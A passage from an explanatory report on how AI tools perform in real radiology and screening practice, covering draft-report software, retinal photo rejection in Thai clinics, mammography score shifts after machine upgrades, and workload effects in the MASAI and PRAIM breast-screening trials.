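|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.8% | 3.3% |

That is one fewer significant discrepancy for every 50 CT scans or 67 chest X-rays, a large gain for software that is also meant to save time. Northwestern may have seen nothing similar because its model was less advanced, with only about 211 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), which is tiny by current standards. Reviewers didn't know the source of each report, but the two groups of cases may still have differed. If the radiologists who used First Read were already more careful, or had easier cases, part of the gain would not be due to the software. The company that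 sells the product also announced the result.

First Read is still investigational. The FDA has given it a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review of promising devices, but hasn't cleared it for sale, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting*. The designation covers four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, so the CT results are for a use it doesn't cover.

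AI drafts may also help junior radiologists write better reports. In the prospective study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two juniors reported each patient's X-ray, one starting from an AI draft and the other without one. The reports that began as drafts averaged 4.36 for quality, and the others averaged 4.12. A senior revised the reports before they were released, so patients may have received much the same report either way.

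### Typing, forms and AI-filled forms

Drafting software saves some of the work of composing text, but a simple form can do that too. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the form from that of the AI in an experiment at University Hospital Aachen in Germany. Eight readers reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays three times, once in their own words, once on a form that lists findings and grades of severity, and once on the same form with the AI's answers already filled in. The sessions were at least two weeks apart, and a camera system tracked the readers' eyes. The reference answer was the majority vote of six experts, and kappa measures agreement with it, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect.

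| Average per X-ray | Free text | Empty form | Form filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting time | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time with eyes resting on the report | 11 seconds | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Rapid eye movements over the X-ray | 205 | 123 | 97 |

The form accounts for 51 of the 63 seconds saved, and the AI for only 12. A department that already reports on forms would therefore save much less than 63 seconds by adding AI. The experiment probably also overstates how much time the form saves. Readers seem to have typed their free text, whereas most radiologists dictate. Every item on the form was preset to "none" or "normal", so a normal X-ray needed no entries. The form was also short, covering only an enlarged heart and four kinds of change in or around the lungs. It left out collapsed lungs and the position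 of tubes, although all the X-rays came from intensive care.

The form alone barely changed accuracy, but the AI's answers clearly raised it. The four novices, two of them medical students, improved most. The other four, who had reported about 4,500 chest X-rays each, stayed at roughly the same level. Yu and colleagues tested working radiologists, whereas these novices had reported only 75 chest X-rays on average, so AI may well help beginners even if years of practice later make little difference to how much it helps.

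With a form, novices spent a larger share of their time looking at the X-ray and less at the report. The experienced readers looked mainly at the X-ray in all three conditions. Eye movements did not differ significantly between the empty and the filled-in form, so there was no clear sign that readers searched the image less when the answers were already on the screen. With only eight readers, though, the study could have missed a moderate drop in searching.

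The AI's unedited answers reached a kappa of 0.81, so readers' changes moved the reports further from the experts' verdict on average. Khoobi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that readers engaged critically with the AI, but critical engagement doesn't help patients if it replaces right answers with wrong ones. The AI did have the advantage of being trained on more than 120,000 X-rays from the same hospital. More of the edits might be justified at hospitals where radiologists draw the line between "mild" and "moderate" congestion differently.

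### Earlier images and records

Radiologists in the earlier case studies complained that AI tools had no information about the patient. A system that reads old images and records could address some of these complaints, and Northwestern's model already does so to a modest extent. It receives the new X-ray, one earlier image, the reason for the examination and the name of the radiologist who will sign the report.

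Huang and colleagues also used its drafts to look for unexpected collapsed lungs. The system was meant to exclude small, inconsequential collapses and patients with recent chest surgery, which is close to what the Danish radiologists had wanted from the AI4XRAY prototype. It ran silently on 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78. The final reports confirmed a collapsed lung in 56 of these, a high share for such a rare finding, and 30 of the flagged X-rays led a radiologist to call the ordering doctor's team. The flags were ready after a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists took 24.5 minutes to notify anyone.

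The trade-off was lower sensitivity, as the system missed 9 of the 33 cases it was built to find. It also introduced a new dependence on up-to-date electronic records. Six of the 30 flags that led to a call concerned patients whom the system should have excluded, because their location or earlier reports had not reached the record in time. A hospital that updates its records slowly would get worse flags from the same model. At the four Kenyan sites with paper referrals, the model would not receive the reason for the examination until someone typed it in.

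Radiologists also want far more than one earlier image. A participant in the Danish and Kenyan fieldwork had asked for a comparison of the last five images, and a slow-growing nodule may not change visibly between the last two.

### House style, language and readers

The model's inputs include the radiologist's name, presumably because colleagues phrase the same finding differently. Matching each radiologist's phrasing could spare them some rewording, but a new locum has no past reports for the model to imitate. The model might also learn to leave out whatever a radiologist tends to leave out.

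Radiologists at Northwestern still edited heavily. They changed, added or deleted words equal to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays. These figures don't show how often the draft was wrong. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) offers a better test, which counts two reports as equivalent if the treating doctor would reach the same diagnosis and make the same decisions after reading either. Replacing "no pneumothorax" with "lungs fully expanded" would pass that test, while changing "small" to "large" might not.

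Differences between colleagues also affect software that checks finished reports, a tool radiologists in Denmark and Kenya had asked for. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), a language model checked 638 reports for errors and contradictions. It flagged 4.8% of one radiologist's reports and 27.5% of another's, but rated only six of the flags as critical. The second radiologist may be careless, or the model may just be flagging an unfamiliar way of organising a report.

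A Danish hospital could not use Northwestern's model as it is, because the model was trained on one American group's reports. A newer language model could easily be made to write fluent Danish, but it would also have to use words such as "infiltration" as local doctors understand them. Radiologists in Denmark and Kenya already understand that word differently. A form like Aachen's needs translating only once, but it has no natural place for the advice that the radiologist at the Kenyan imaging clinic gives to nurses in remote places. The input to Northwestern's model doesn't include who will read the report, so the model couldn't replace "pneumonia" with a list of symptoms to check to suit the reader.

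### Editing time and unnoticed errors

Whether a draft saves time depends on what it replaces. Suppose that dictating a report takes 60 seconds, checking a draft takes 25, and repairing a faulty one takes another 70. Drafts then save time on average if fewer than half are faulty. But in a clinic where most X-rays are normal, a radiologist may insert a standard normal report in ten seconds. Checking a draft instead takes 15 seconds longer, even if the draft is perfect.

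Errors that the radiologist fails to notice are harder to measure. Hall (2026) reports that Aidoc itself has acknowledged the problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Better drafts won't necessarily solve it. If one draft in ten contains a serious error and radiologists catch nine out of ten of these errors, 1% of reports go out with an error from the draft. If a later version makes a serious error in only one draft in 50, but radiologists have come to trust it and catch only half of them, the result is still 1%.

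The collapsed lungs missed at Northwestern show what such an error might look like. In eight of the nine cases, the radiologist had described the collapse as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft reported no significant collapse. A radiologist who is already unsure may accept a confident sentence in the draft. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes that software show the source of each drafted sentence, such as a measurement, an earlier image or the AI's own reading, and flag unsupported claims. The radiologist would then know which sentences to check first, but checking the sources takes time, and saving time is the main reason to buy the software.

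A draft that is ready within seconds could also solve the timing problem in intensive care, if the hospital showed it to the ward before a radiologist had read it. Emergency departments at US teaching hospitals already use trainees' preliminary reports in a similar way. Doctors may act on a trainee's report, and a senior corrects it later, sometimes after treatment has begun. At UCLH, the senior's correction might come a week later, so for feeding tubes the unsigned draft would in effect be the report. It would have to include the position of the tube's tip, and the radiographer would still have to plug in the machine before anyone could read the draft.

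## Equipment and image quality: eye screening in Thailand and mammography machines

Unlike the intensive-care doctors in London, nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand had their images at once, but the AI tool they were testing often rejected them. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Eye photographs are not part of radiology, but poor images cause the same difficulty for this software as for a chest X-ray tool.

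### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and it aims to screen 60% of these patients every year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). That comes to 13,500 patients a year for each specialist, or more than 50 every working day.

Before they had the AI, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks. The doctor usually replied within one or two weeks, so a patient could wait up to 10 weeks in all. The AI was expected to give an answer in under 10 minutes with over 90% accuracy. Beede and colleagues found that nurses also hoped to learn from it and to use its results as proof when doctors dismissed the nurses' readings.

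The screening camera photographs the back of the eye through the pupil, which narrows in bright light and lets in less of the flash. Many nurses worked in poor lighting and photographed dozens of patients an hour. Google had trained the model on high-quality images and designed it to reject any below a quality threshold, and it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs. The share of patients affected was probably higher, because one rejected photograph is enough to spoil a screening. If a fifth of images fail and each patient has one per eye, 20% to 40% of patients have at least one failure, depending on how often both eyes fail.

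When the software rejected an image, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet caused further delays. At one clinic, where patients had been waiting since six in the morning, the nurse could screen only ten in the first two hours.

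Rejecting a blurred image is reasonable, since it may hide disease, but many patients then had to travel. Under the old system, a specialist would have looked at the same photograph remotely and might have been able to read it. Sending rejected images to a specialist in this way would have taken some weeks, but it would have spared many people the journey. Google's team planned to train nurses to judge borderline cases themselves and considered adjusting the model to handle imperfect images. The tool did help when it worked, and Beede said that one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own was "unstoppable" with it.

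### Later evidence on eye screening

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, measured the Google tool's accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites. Among 7,651 patients, the tool detected sight-threatening retinopathy with 94.7% accuracy, so it was nearly as accurate in the clinics as in the laboratory. The study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, at the same time as the fieldwork, so it can't show whether later changes solved the problems the nurses described.

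The tool and the screening procedure led to referrals for 31.5% of patients. That figure includes both people with eye disease or poor vision and people whose photographs were unreadable, so it doesn't show how many were referred only because of a bad image. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not test how the tool would perform in a clinic without them. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary, describes several of the tool's supposed advantages as plausible but unproven.

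In India, where Google's sister company Verily introduced its screening algorithm in 2019, image quality is also a problem for community screening. In *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2021) explain that it isn't practical for staff there to give everyone drops to widen the pupils, and that handheld cameras often fail without them. They built an AI that judges only whether a photograph is good enough to read. If it ran on the camera, the photographer could retake a poor photograph before the patient left.

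Training the photographer may help more than changing the software. In a US comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were unreadable, versus 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialty clinics. Differences between the patients could explain part of the gap.

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

A nurse knows straight away when a tool rejects an image, but there is no such warning when a tool accepts an unfamiliar kind of image and gives it a misleading score. Researchers at the breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, found this problem when they ran Mia, a commercial mammography tool, on 55,916 past screening examinations from 2016 to 2019.

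Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and the manufacturer had set the threshold for recalling a woman for further tests at 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Yet the area under the curve was 0.95, so Mia was very good at ranking women with cancer above women without it. Its developers had trained it on images from several manufacturers, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic model that Aberdeen used.

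The manufacturer then calculated a new threshold from local images, which exposed a second problem. Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Each jump coincided with an upgrade to that machine's software, and Mia itself had not changed.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, with the first local threshold | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
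| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The jumps came on different dates, so a change in which women attended is unlikely to explain them. The human readers apparently did not find the new images more suspicious.

The manufacturer eventually set two thresholds, 0.27 for the old machine software and 0.43 for the new. These lowered Mia's recall rate to 13.0%, still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%. Mia would have recalled about 16,000 fewer of the 45,444 women in the test set than at the original setting. It would also have flagged 21 fewer of the 303 cancers that screening had found, or about one fewer for every 760 recalls avoided.

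### Why a fixed threshold fails

A mammography machine records how much radiation passes through the breast, and its software turns the measurements into a picture, adjusting properties such as contrast and sharpness. A neural network's score depends on the picture's pixel values, so a software upgrade that sharpens edges can raise the scores of thousands of healthy women at once.

A simple model shows how much a small shift matters. Suppose healthy women's scores, after rescaling, follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of women with cancer follow the same curve centred on 2.3, which gives an area under the curve of 0.95, as in Aberdeen. With a threshold of 1.28 and a shift s in every score, the software flags

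healthy women: 1 − Φ(1.28 − s)

women with cancer: 1 − Φ(1.28 − s − 2.3)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Shift in every score | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 85% |
| Up by 0.75 | 30% | 96% |
| Down by 0.75 | 2% | 61% |

Shifting every score up by three quarters of a standard deviation triples the false alarms, about the same increase as the upgrade caused in Aberdeen. The area under the curve stays at 0.95 because the ranking doesn't change. Raising the threshold by the same amount would restore the original error rates.

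The downward shift is more dangerous. Radiologists would quickly complain if alerts tripled, but they might welcome fewer alerts and take a long time to notice that the software was missing four cancers in ten.

### One threshold on three machines

Blum, Morant and colleagues found something close to that downward shift in a Swiss screening programme. For *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), they ran the commercial tool ProFound AI on 22,673 past mammograms from three makes of machine. They first chose the best single threshold for all three makes, 23 on the tool's scale of 0 to 100, and then the best threshold for each make.

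| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Cancers missed at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers missed at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |

The table includes only cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Separate thresholds reduced the share of mammograms flagged overall from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the tool still missed about a quarter of the cancers on the Philips machine. An executive at the tool's manufacturer told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the misses. Only 33 of the cancers were imaged on the Philips machine, so the tool's true miss rate there is uncertain. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the separate thresholds on the same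 images, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new images.

The scores could mislead radiologists who read images from all three machines. The median score for a cancer was 75 on the Siemens machine and 28 on the Philips. A radiologist used to Siemens images might see a 28 on a Philips image and be less suspicious of cancer than they should be.

Google's mammography tool had trouble with the same model of Hologic machine as Mia did. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, report that the tool would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on that model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic machine. They then tested it silently at 12 London sites of two screening services, with thresholds based mainly on images from around 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% of women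 at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, and the tool's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the human reader, whose rate was now 4.7% at both services. The tool met that target at one service but was 5.3 points above the human reader at the other. Besides the difference in machines, human readers had become more selective since 2016 and the mix of women had changed.

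### When moving the threshold is not enough

A new threshold works only if the software still ranks patients well, because changing the threshold can't correct a poor ranking. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray AI Tool* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) followed a model for detecting COVID-19 at 12 hospitals in Minnesota. The model's area under the curve, which measures how well it ranks patients, was above 0.95 on public image collections. It fell to 0.80 on later images from the same hospitals, to 0.76 and 0.72 at two outside hospital groups, and to 0.70 in live use.

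In the public collections, the COVID-19 images came largely from Spain and the images without COVID-19 from American hospitals. A model can score well on such a set by recognising where an X-ray was taken. The researchers had tried to prevent this by restricting the model to the lung area of each image. Performance dropped in live use partly because the model ran only on people without a positive test, and mild COVID-19 often leaves little trace on an X-ray.

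Performance then stayed roughly stable for 19 weeks, so a poor result at launch doesn't necessarily mean that a tool will keep getting worse. But the last 12 of those weeks included only 258 positive X-rays, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. A filter also set aside about 10% of images for people to read, such as side views mislabelled as frontal.

Image problems sometimes make an AI tool less accurate for only a few patients. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025) tested a brain-bleed detector on 682 CT scans of patients with head injuries in Poitiers, France. It had a sensitivity of 88.8% and a specificity of 92.1%. In their experience, it works less well in neurosurgical patients with implants such as shunts (tubes that drain fluid from the brain), because metal distorts the image, but they did not measure this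 effect.

The explanation is plausible because fresh blood looks bright on CT and metal can produce bright streaks. Of the tool's 46 false alarms, 9 came from a related distortion that dense material causes and 16 from harmless calcium deposits, which are also bright. Raising the threshold for everyone would suppress false alarms around implants, but the tool would then miss bleeds in other patients. A neurosurgical unit would do better to test the tool on its own patients' past scans and, if necessary, ignore the tool's output for people with implants.

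### What a site can do, and what it costs

| Measure | What it can detect or prevent | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past local images | A bad threshold, or poor ranking, before launch | Thousands of images with known outcomes |
| Set a threshold for each machine and software version | Shifted scores | New cancer cases after every upgrade, and the manufacturer's help |
| Track the share of images flagged | Sudden shifts | Little work, but it doesn't count missed cancers |
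| Compare results with later diagnoses | Falling accuracy | Months or years of waiting |
| Postpone machine upgrades | Shifts that an upgrade would cause | Staff also go without the upgrade's improvements |
| Scan an artificial breast before and after an upgrade | Changes in image processing | It may not predict scores for real women |

Aberdeen gave Mia's manufacturer 16,204 examinations for the first recalibration. Too few of them came from after the upgrade, so the service had to supply 35 more cancer cases. At about eight cancers per 1,000 women, a service of that size needs almost three months to find 35. In the meantime, it would have to switch the AI off or use it with the wrong threshold.

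Tracking the share of flagged images is much faster than measuring sensitivity. If the AI normally flags 10 of every 100 mammograms from a machine, chance will rarely push the number above 16, so a jump to 30 is obvious within about a week on a busy machine. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations for each group of women. Aberdeen's service would need six to ten months to do that many, even counting all women together. A site whose machines keep the raw measurements could get an earlier answer by processing the same examinations with the old and new software and comparing the AI's scores.

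Even a well-informed site may find recalibration too difficult. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial of Mia in Aberdeen, with a newer version of the tool. The manufacturer recommended recalibrating it first, but the team lacked the time and the approvals. They used thresholds based on the older local images and paused all changes to the mammography machines during the seven-month study. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, close to the 13.0% in the earlier work, so the compromise seems to have worked for that period, though a screening service can't put off upgrades indefinitely.

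Monitoring also has to count the images that have no AI result. In the Aberdeen trial, old code ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI. Mia could not process another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. These women lost much less than the Thai patients whose eye photographs the software rejected, because two people read every mammogram in Aberdeen anyway.

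## Breast screening with one reader or two

*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (2008) reports that double reading, in which two people read every mammogram as in Aberdeen, is standard practice in at least 12 European countries but not in the United States. It cites studies in which a second reader raised the number of cancers found by 4 to 14%. Double reading also requires twice as much reading, nearly all of it for women who don't have cancer. AI can take over some of the second readings, but only in places that use double reading.

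### Computer-aided detection in the United States

In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms, which marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. Laboratory tests on selected mammograms had shown high sensitivity.

A study of the software's everyday use appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during that time, so the researchers could compare results at those seven before and after.

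| At the seven facilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies, per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |

With the software, facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000 mammograms and found almost the same number of cancers. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but only 156 women had cancer in the period with the software, so the study could also have missed a real improvement. The mammograms were mostly on film, and the radiologists were still getting used to the software.

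Lehman, Wellman and colleagues addressed most of these objections in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software with 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

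Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The radiologists may have relaxed when the software marked nothing. But they used it for most of their mammograms, perhaps especially the difficult ones, so Lehman and colleagues rightly advise caution about this result.

By then most American clinics had the software. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. Medicare paid about $7 per examination, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total at over $400 million a year. A clinic received the money whether or not the software changed a diagnosis.

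The software's marks were also almost all false. Even if it raised the number of cancers found by a fifth, which Lehman and colleagues call the most optimistic view, for every 1,000 women it would find one more cancer and add 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. At five seconds per mark, a radiologist would spend three to six hours dismissing them. Each mammogram had only one reader to begin with, so the software could not make up for this time by removing a reading.

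A study by Gromet found that the software made a single reader more sensitive with only a small increase in recalls, a result that AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* contrasts with the 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton. Gromet considered double reading unaffordable for most American practices, so the software was the only second opinion they were likely to get. That is a fair reason to want the software, but the larger 2015 study found no sign of this benefit.

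### The older software as a second reader

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports an English trial that tested software of this kind for a different purpose, to replace one of two readers. The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres, most of them to a group whose mammograms were read both by two radiologists and by one radiologist with the software. Of the 227 cancers in the comparison, two radiologists found 199 and one radiologist with the software found 198. The recall rate was 3.9% with the software and 3.4% with two readers, a small but statistically significant difference.

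So England could have halved its readings without finding fewer cancers, with software that had no measurable benefit in American clinics. If the software helped one English reader as much as a second reader would have, it should have helped American readers too. Perhaps readers take the software's marks more seriously in a trial than in ordinary practice. American radiologists also recalled about 9% of women in the 2015 study, so they may already have been recalling many of the doubtful cases that the software or a second reader would have picked up in England.

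A British analysis in the review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* found that equipment, training and the extra recalls cost more than the programme would save through fewer readings.

### A Swedish trial that sorts women by risk

Newer software scores the whole examination, so screening programs can use the score to decide which mammograms need a second reader. Older software was poorly suited to this because it put marks on so many of the mammograms of healthy women.

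Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report results from the MASAI trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score before they started, but turned on the AI's marks only after finishing their own reading. Their instructions were to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 39% of these women, so they did not simply follow the software.

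| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and recalled only seven more healthy women. The size of the increase in cancers found is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 9% to 51%, but a decrease is very unlikely.

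Finding more cancers helps women only if the extra cancers would have harmed them. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, and treating those does harm without benefit. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

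Better evidence comes from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. They include cancers that radiologists overlooked and cancers that grew quickly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that was not significant. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

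Those rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers at the first examination but prevented only about 11, if any, from appearing over the next two years. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Some might never have caused harm. Counting cancers at the next screening would help show how many of the 65 belong to each group.

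This is still a strong result for programmes with two readers, because screening with AI appears to have found at least as many dangerous cancers with little more than half the readings. But the trial had no group with a single reader and no AI, which is the usual practice in American clinics, so it doesn't show how much the software would add there.

### A German study in which radiologists chose

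The largest study of AI in breast screening, PRAIM, took place in Germany's double-reading programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the results of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study.

The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could reconsider. Unlike the older software, it did not alert radiologists to problems they had already seen.

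For each mammogram, both radiologists decided separately whether to open it in the AI software or in their usual program, and nobody assigned women to one or the other. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of the radiologists used the AI software.

Radiologists could see the normal tag before they chose which program to use, which skewed the comparison. Some read all the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI software, where they could go through them quickly, and then switched to their usual program for the rest. At first, the AI software could not enlarge all four of a patient's images together, and annotations did not transfer well between programs, which made it awkward to discuss suspicious cases with colleagues. As a result, 59% of mammograms in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53% in the other group.

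Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They weighted the results to balance the two groups on the normal tag and on which radiologists had read the mammograms.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

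The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers detected and turned a large increase in recalls into a slight decrease. It may well be right, since radiologists who liked the AI software may, for example, have been the ones who recall more women. But the conclusion depends heavily on the statistical model, whereas MASAI balanced its groups by random assignment.

The two groups may still be somewhat imbalanced, because the tag only separates normal mammograms from all others. Among mammograms without a normal tag, the software rated 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the other group as highly suspicious, before any adjustment for who read them, so the AI group may have had slightly more cancer to find. The researchers checked for hidden bias by applying their method to a comparison where AI could have had no effect. The difference was a reassuring 0.8%, but the confidence interval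 ran from −10% to 12%. Since the estimated benefit of AI was 18%, a bias large enough to explain half of it is hard to rule out.

The safety net provides more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women concerned turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That is probably true of many, but each woman had a second reader, who might have spotted the cancer without AI. More than half of the additional cancers after adjustment were in situ, a less favourable mix than in Sweden.

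Two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, including those tagged normal, so the tags did not reduce the number of readings. The paper's 57% reduction in workload is a hypothetical figure that assumes nobody reads the mammograms tagged normal.

### Readings for 1,000 women

Screening 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings if two radiologists read every mammogram. It takes 1,072 if one radiologist reads each of 928 mammograms and two read each of the other 72, as in MASAI. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, it takes 1,000 readings, and software that only assists the reader doesn't change that number.

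| Rule for 1,000 women | Usual number of readings | Readings with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, reduced to one for the 928 at lower risk | 2,000 | 1,072 | −46% |
| Two readers, with AI as an aid to both | 2,000 | 2,000 | None |
| One reader, with AI as an aid | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| One reader, plus a second for the 72 at highest risk | 1,000 | 1,072 | +7% |
| One reader, but nobody reads the 567 that AI calls normal | 1,000 | 433 | −57% |

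The Swedish rule would thus cut a European programme's readings almost in half but slightly increase an American clinic's, even if the software performed identically in both. The increase might be worthwhile, because the clinic could give its highest-risk patients a second reader for 7% more work, though MASAI doesn't show how many extra cancers the second reader would find.

If every mammogram in a double-reading programme still has at least one human reader, the percentage of readings saved is half the percentage of women who get only one. In Denmark, AI reduced the reading workload by 33.5% according to de Vries and colleagues, which would mean that about two thirds of women had only one reader. The saving can't exceed 50% unless some mammograms have no human reader. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal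 that would cut human readings by about 70%. For 1,000 women, that would leave 600 of the usual 2,000 readings, so at least 400 women would have no human reader. On past examinations, the proposal would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

MASAI's reported saving is 44% rather than 46%, mainly because radiologists also met to discuss difficult cases. They held these meetings for just under 4% of women in each group. If each meeting counts as two readings, the totals almost exactly match those Hernström and colleagues report.

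AI would reduce reading time by less than it reduces the number of readings, because it removes the easy ones. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI software spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram it tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. Leaving the 57% tagged as normal unread would therefore save only about 43% of the reading time. Kelly and colleagues found a similar gap when they simulated replacing the second reader with Google's software on past British mammograms. This eliminated half the initial readings but cut reading time by 32%, presumably because people still had to settle disagreements.

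In a single-reader system, then, whether AI can reduce the workload depends on whether a woman can get a normal result that no radiologist has checked. PRAIM gives a rough idea of the risk. Of the 2,881 cancers found, 45 were in women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, or about one for every 10,000 women screened. The 45 is a minimum because it excludes cancers that the software and the radiologists both missed, and their number is not yet known. However, radiologists also recalled about 3,000 women with normal tags who did not have cancer, and these women would have been spared the visit if the software's result had been final. Even if patients accepted the risk, someone would have to decide who is liable for a missed cancer.

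### Staffing and better software

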